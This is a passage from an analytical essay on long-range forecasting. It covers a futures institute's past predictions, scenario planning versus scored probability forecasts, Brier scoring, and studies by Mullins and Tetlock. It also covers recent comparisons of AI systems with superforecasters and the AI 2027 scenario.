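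The reviewer also found a passage on Ebola that later events had contradicted. The Institute had written that the disease was frightening at first but died out quickly without killing many people. The West African epidemic that began in late 2013 killed more than 11,000.

The review is a useful but informal check. The reviewer chose which forecasts to discuss and did not state a rule for what counted as a hit. A month later, Sogeti Labs' *Technology Predictions from the Past* (2015) judged the same forecast similarly, but its wording is so close to the earlier review's that it should not count as a second opinion.

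### Superstruct and the pandemic

In 2008 the Institute tried a different way of making forecasts, an online game called *Superstruct*. Players imagined their own lives in a 2019 in which the world faced five "superthreats". One was a respiratory pandemic, and the others concerned food, energy, online security and mass displacement. More than 5,000 people used blogs and wikis to propose ways to cooperate against the threats.

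Covid-19 appeared in December 2019, the year in which the Institute had set the game. Jane McGonigal, one of its designers, has since presented the game as evidence that people can prepare for events that seem unthinkable. The Institute of Design's *Meaningful Work with Marina Gorbis* (2021) similarly introduces Gorbis as having worked on a project about a worldwide pandemic years before Covid, without naming the project.

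The match is striking, but it is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The Institute usually looks about ten years ahead, so the year came from that habit rather than from any estimate of when a pandemic would start. The threat was not unusual either. The world had suffered three influenza pandemics in the previous 90 years, which at a steady rate gives about a 31% chance of at least one in any 11-year period. Another arrived in 2009, a year after the game. GBN's Peter Schwartz and the journalist Peter Leyden had already included a global plague among ten possible spoilers in "The Long Boom", their optimistic 1997 article for *Wired*.

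The designers did not intend the game as a prediction and gave no probability for any of the threats. A better defence is that players practised thinking about quarantine before they had to live through it. That would be valuable, but showing it would require comparing players with similar people who had not played, because those who enjoyed the game and remembered it in 2020 are the most likely to report that it helped.

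### The claim about 85% of jobs

The Institute's most widely repeated recent forecast comes from *The Next Era of Human-Machine Partnerships*, a 2017 report with the computer company Dell Technologies. Experts at an Institute workshop estimated that around 85% of the jobs that "today's learners" would be doing in 2030 had not been invented yet. Headlines often shortened this to 85% of all jobs in 2030.

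The difference matters a great deal. If the learners of 2017 make up a third of the workforce in 2030, and everyone else does an existing kind of job, new kinds of job will be only about 28% of the total even if the estimate is right for those learners.

The original figure was also based on little evidence. About 20 experts took part in the project, and the published estimate had no range and no definition of when a job counts as new. Gordon and Helmer had at least shown how far their experts disagreed.

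Similar figures were already circulating. In 2017 the BBC's statistics programme *More or Less* investigated the claim that 65% of schoolchildren would end up in jobs that did not yet exist, and could not find research to support it. In a later study, the economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The workshop's experts expected a larger change among young workers in 13 years than Autor's team found over 78 years.

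AI could still speed up the creation of new kinds of jobs before 2030. But many of the largest occupations in the United States, including nurses, shop assistants, cooks and home care workers, have existed for a long time, and young people still enter them in large numbers. The forecast could still be counted as correct if a nurse who uses AI is considered to have a new job, but by that standard most clerical jobs became new jobs in the 1990s because of office computers.

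### The Institute in 2026

Gorbis still leads the Institute. Its 2024 tax filing lists Rachel Hatch as chief operating officer, Steve Milovich as chair of the board, and Johansen and McGonigal as staff. The Institute sells memberships and custom research, as well as training in forecasting and design for individuals and organisations.

The Institute's fee income fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, from $13.3 million to $8.8 million, and it lost nearly $2.5 million over 2023 and 2024. It ended 2024 with net assets of about $1.6 million, roughly two months of spending, which leaves little spare money for work that nobody has commissioned. Demand for its services can fall for many reasons, so the decline is not a measure of how good its forecasts were.

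Much of its recent work concerns AI. In March 2024 it published a Japanese-language report on the future of organisations and work, Camacho's *AI を活用した組織と仕事の未来*, in connection with a consulting subsidiary of the technology company NTT Data. The report uses three horizons, a common foresight framework that distinguishes today's declining arrangements, those that may eventually replace them, and the transition in between. So does the Institute's course "Three Horizons of AI", which takes six hours over three online sessions.

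Members also receive a new Map of the Decade for 2024–2034, which the Institute advertises in *Vantage circle* as exclusive research. The Institute has put the 2005 map online, so anyone can now check it against events. Outsiders will be able to check the new map in 2034 only if the Institute releases it.

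## Foresight consulting compared with scored probability forecasting

Most foresight consultants would say that their old forecasts shouldn't be judged by whether they came true. Saffo (2008), in *Embracing Uncertainty*, described a forecaster's job as mapping a "cone of uncertainty", the range of possible events, which widens further into the future. Saffo's rules included assuming you are wrong and forecasting often. Marina Gorbis, the Institute's director, made a similar case in *Five Principles for Thinking Like a Futurist* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2019), whose first principle is "Forget about predictions". Gorbis accepts that people are getting better at predicting single events such as elections, but thinks nobody can predict large social and technical transformations. On this view, thinking through many possibilities works like an inoculation, because it leaves an organisation better prepared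 if one of them happens.

Hines, a consultant who also taught futures studies at the University of Houston, gave a fuller defence in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009). He pointed out that clients act on a forecast, or fail to, at about the time they receive it, so how it turns out years later matters little to them. A forecast may be correct and go unused, or be wrong and still lead a client to do something useful.

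A scenario may lead a client to spend heavily on something useless, as Knight Ridder did when it invested in videotex. A client who takes several futures seriously still has to decide how much to spend on each. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss, it pays for itself on average only if the loss has more than a 10% chance of happening. The client therefore needs an estimate of that chance, which a story about the loss does not provide.

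### What could count against a foresight service

Gorbis's comparison with inoculation suggests a fair test of scenario workshops. Researchers test a vaccine by giving it to some volunteers, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. A company with 40 regional offices could send 20, chosen at random, to a workshop, then compare how quickly the two groups responded to later shocks. It would have to decide in advance what counts as a good response. If the offices that attended did no better, that would be evidence against the workshop, even if some of its scenarios came true.

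Saffo's cone could be tested too, if it came with a percentage. Without one, a forecaster can always draw a cone wide enough to include whatever happens. One standard rule scores a range that the forecaster expects to contain the answer 80% of the time. It adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the answer falls outside it, and a lower total is better. Suppose one forecaster expects 10 to 30 million households to buy a service, another expects 5 to 60 million, and 33 million do. The first scores 20 + 10 × 3 = 50 and the second scores 55, so the narrower range gets the better score even though the answer fell outside it.

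In 2009 Hines reviewed 107 forecasts for 2025 that he, Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie had made in the 1990s for 18 large organisations. They had called 83 of the forecasts highly probable. Hines rated 71 of the 107, or 66%, as on track. More than a dozen other futurists gave the forecasts an average rating of 3.42 out of 5, compared with Hines's 4.05. Hines noted that another futurist, Edward Cornish, had found 23 hits among 34 forecasts from 1967, or 68%, and he took the similar figures as a sign that futurists are more accurate than people assume. But Cornish was counting events that had already happened, while Hines was judging whether events would happen over the next 16 years.

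Those years have now passed. The table gives new verdicts on seven of the forecasts that Hines rated on track, chosen because their outcomes are fairly clear. A sample this small and hand-picked cannot give a hit rate.

| Forecast for 2025 | What had happened by the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation is effective for many practical purposes | Phones translated text and speech between major languages | Right |
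| AI helps professionals and does routine tasks | Both were common | Right |
| Several trials have altered an asteroid's path | NASA changed one asteroid's orbit, in 2022 | Partly right |
| Energy use per person in advanced nations is 66% of its 1990 level | It fell, but by well under a third overall | Wrong |
| Factory-made housing is the norm in advanced nations | Builders still put up most new homes on site | Wrong |
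| Fuel cells are a predominant source of power | They supplied a tiny share | Wrong |
| Antarctic icebergs supply water to dry regions | Nobody had done this | Wrong |

### The Brier score

Scoring is much simpler when a forecaster states a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score. The scorer counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares the difference between that number and the stated probability, and averages the results over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

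The rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely expects to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by saying so. Claiming certainty would worsen the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

A set of four workshop scenarios can be scored only if the team gives each one a probability. Suppose the team gives one scenario 70% and the others 10% each, and exactly one comes true. The score is the average squared gap between each probability and its outcome, counted as 1 for the scenario that comes true and 0 for the rest. It is 0.03 if the favourite comes true and 0.33 if one of the others does. If the team gave no probabilities, a critic could assume 25% for each, which scores about 0.19 whichever comes true, but that would be the critic's forecast, not the team's.

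Clients will form their own idea of how likely each scenario is, and added detail can make a scenario seem likelier than it is. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended that year. The combination cannot be likelier than the suspension alone, which could also happen for other reasons. Yet the average estimate, a geometric mean, was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

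A question about a 30% fall in American oil consumption produced a smaller effect. The average estimate was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Each participant saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves directly, and all the estimates were tiny. But the added details could only make the event less likely, and in the Polish case professionals rated the detailed version more than three times as likely. A client reading the Institute's "artifacts from the future", which are designed to be vivid, could easily make the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was possible, but they objected to using them as the main way of judging how likely something is.

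### What old long-range forecasts can teach

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts tend to be at ten years or more, and found that surprisingly little can be learned from past exercises. Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. Researchers judging a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have a million people by 2000 had to work from figures for other years.

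Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so their hit rates are hard to judge. Being right half the time is fine for someone who claimed 50% confidence but poor for someone who claimed 90%. Some subjects are easier to forecast than others, so a weather forecaster may have a better Brier score than an equally skilled person who forecasts new social movements. A fair comparison needs a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the same time or an extension of the existing trend, and old exercises seldom have one.

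Muehlhauser also complained that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because few exercises included any plan to check the results. He added that without randomised trials it is hard to tell why one method did better than another, and that the old exercises may not resemble the forecasts a grantmaker needs today. The Institute's 2005 map shares several of these faults.

Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2018 study by Mullins. The researchers began with 17 documents and dropped one that only cited other people's forecasts. They found 769 forecasts in the other 16 and could verify 435 of them. They then removed 12 with extreme errors, all of them failures, and analysed the remaining 423.

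A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within a set margin on either side of the predicted date. The margin was 30% of the time between the forecast and its predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. If the forecast gave its own range of dates, that range applied instead. The table leaves out two categories with eight or fewer forecasts each.

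| Method | Forecasts analysed | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 78 | 38 | 49% |
| Trends described in words | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 41 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 40 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 10 | 17% |

Both kinds of trend analysis were more accurate than expert opinion, by more than chance would easily explain. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts that the researchers verified came from RAND's 1964 study, and half of the 80 numerical trend forecasts came from one United Nations report on urban and rural population. Population changes slowly and is comparatively easy to forecast. The comparison is therefore largely between one RAND study and a few UN and NASA reports, and their different subjects may explain as much of the gap as their different methods.

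The sample contains nothing by the Institute. Its scenario category is closest to the Institute's later work and draws mainly on Herman Kahn's *The Year 2000*, an OECD study and a workshop on energy.

Mullins also concluded that every method beats an uninformed guess, but the evidence for this is weak. The study put the success rate of a guess at 21% by assuming that an event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. For a forecast made 20 years ahead, the allowed window is 12 years wide, or about a fifth of that span. Few real guesses would be so uninformed. The statistical test also assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing unless the data ruled this out. Expert opinion passed despite scoring below 21%, because there were too few forecasts to be sure it was worse than guessing.

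Muehlhauser found this baseline unconvincing and warned against drawing major conclusions from the study. Another problem was that the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would happen. A 1980 report forecast a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but the population passed 6.35 billion within a few years, so the forecast would count as a success under the 30% rule. That may be reasonable, but the report's readers wanted to know how large the population would be in 2000, not when it would reach 6.35 billion.

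### Tetlock's tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by designing the questions before anyone made a forecast. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 experts questions about politics and economics, each with a fixed set of answers. One question was whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget over the next ten years. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, which gave him a baseline.

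Some of the questions looked 25 years ahead, but few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock's book appeared, so its "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. Tetlock later wrote that experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by five years out. Muehlhauser examined the published scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected from that remark.

Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, entered a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services from 2011 to 2015. It identified a group of unusually accurate volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. Most of the forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the likelier outcome, while superforecasters did much better. Superforecasters were about as accurate a year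 out as they were four months out. This suggests their accuracy might fade slowly, but a year is much shorter than the Institute's usual ten.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. The team had chosen slow-changing subjects to give the experts a fair chance of being right.

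The nuclear result is a counterexample to the idea that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead, though it is only weak evidence against Gorbis. A forecaster can list the countries that might build a bomb and give each a probability, but nobody in 1988 could have made a similar list of the ways the web would change shopping.

Scoring also works poorly for rare disasters, where clients may most want help. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 5%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.0115. Because the difference is only 0.0016, it would take about 100 independent questions to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence. An insurer who believed the second forecaster would charge five times too much. Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* identifies six causes of poor calibration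 for such events. It is therefore reasonable to prepare for a pandemic without an exact probability, provided the preparation is cheap enough to be worthwhile at any plausible probability.

### Forecasting AI, and AI that forecasts

Superforecasters did badly at forecasting recent progress in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and included shorter-range questions to compare their accuracy. It checked the first answers in 2025. Four questions concerned how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and AI experts 24.6%.

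The largest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Their Brier scores on this question were about 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The same advances in AI lay behind all four results, so this is closer to one large error than to four. But the error arose over only three years, and the people who made it had excellent records on other subjects. The 1964 panel's error on intelligent machines was in the opposite direction, so a forecaster who had learned from it to discount predictions about AI would have done badly here.

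AI systems have also become good forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points a question, on a scale where zero is a tie, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. People still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

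The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on its own test in July 2026. The gap had closed quickly there too. As of October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the AI model GPT-4.5 had 0.101. A forecaster would get roughly those scores by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 72% or 68%, respectively.

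The comparison has some weaknesses. The superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Some questions also come from prediction markets, where the current price is already a good forecast. *The copier line*, a critique of the test, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it.

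Metaculus's questions typically close within months. One from spring 2026 was about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A company can now get a good probability estimate for such questions cheaply, but nobody has yet scored these forecasting systems on forecasts ten years ahead.

### Adding probabilities to scenarios

Some forecasters have tried to combine the two approaches. Stephen Millett, who had worked on scenarios at Battelle, defended the use of probabilities in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), treating them as expert judgements rather than measured frequencies. The usual objection is that clients will plan for the most likely scenario and ignore the others. That is a risk, but clients who see no probabilities may plan for the most vivid scenario, which seems worse.

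In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed keeping the long-range scenarios and attaching short-range questions to them. Planners first write several scenarios, then look for near-term events that would be more likely under some scenarios than others. Forecasters give probabilities for those events, and the answers indicate which scenario the world is moving towards.

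A newspaper company could have done this with videotex in 1982. Suppose its planners gave an even chance to a future in which households would pay for text on a screen. They might have judged that most trial customers would stay after charges began with a probability of 80% in that future and 20% otherwise. When customers left in large numbers, as they did at Times Mirror's Gateway, the planners should have cut the chance of the paying future from 50% to 20%:

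0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

Unlike unscored scenarios, the method gives quick feedback on the short-range questions. Its weak point is the link between question and scenario, because the 80% and 20% are guesses, like the strengths in a cross-impact analysis. A forecaster could answer every short-range question well and the planners could still misread what the answers meant for the long run.

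Forecasters can assign probabilities to vague forecasts too, if someone names the judges in advance. Muehlhauser describes a Metaculus question on whether two groups would produce convincing evidence for a disputed nuclear energy technology. Because "convincing" is vague, two named people would settle the question, and three physicists would vote if they disagreed. The Institute could do the same with its maps by estimating the probability that a named panel will agree in 2034 that a given transformation took place. This would take time and money, and the forecast would partly be a prediction of how the judges would rule.

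The best-known recent attempt to combine a story with numbers is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027, and splits into two endings. The authors also published probability estimates for the main steps. At publication, Kokotajlo's own median date was 2028, a year later than in the story.

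In early 2026 the authors checked the scenario's first year and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. By then they had released a new model that put full automation of coding some years later than their original model had, but in spring 2026 they moved their estimates earlier. Outsiders can follow these changes because the authors published dates and probabilities. Many readers still took 2027 as a firm prediction, a mistake that the Istanbul experiment would lead one to expect when a story is so detailed.
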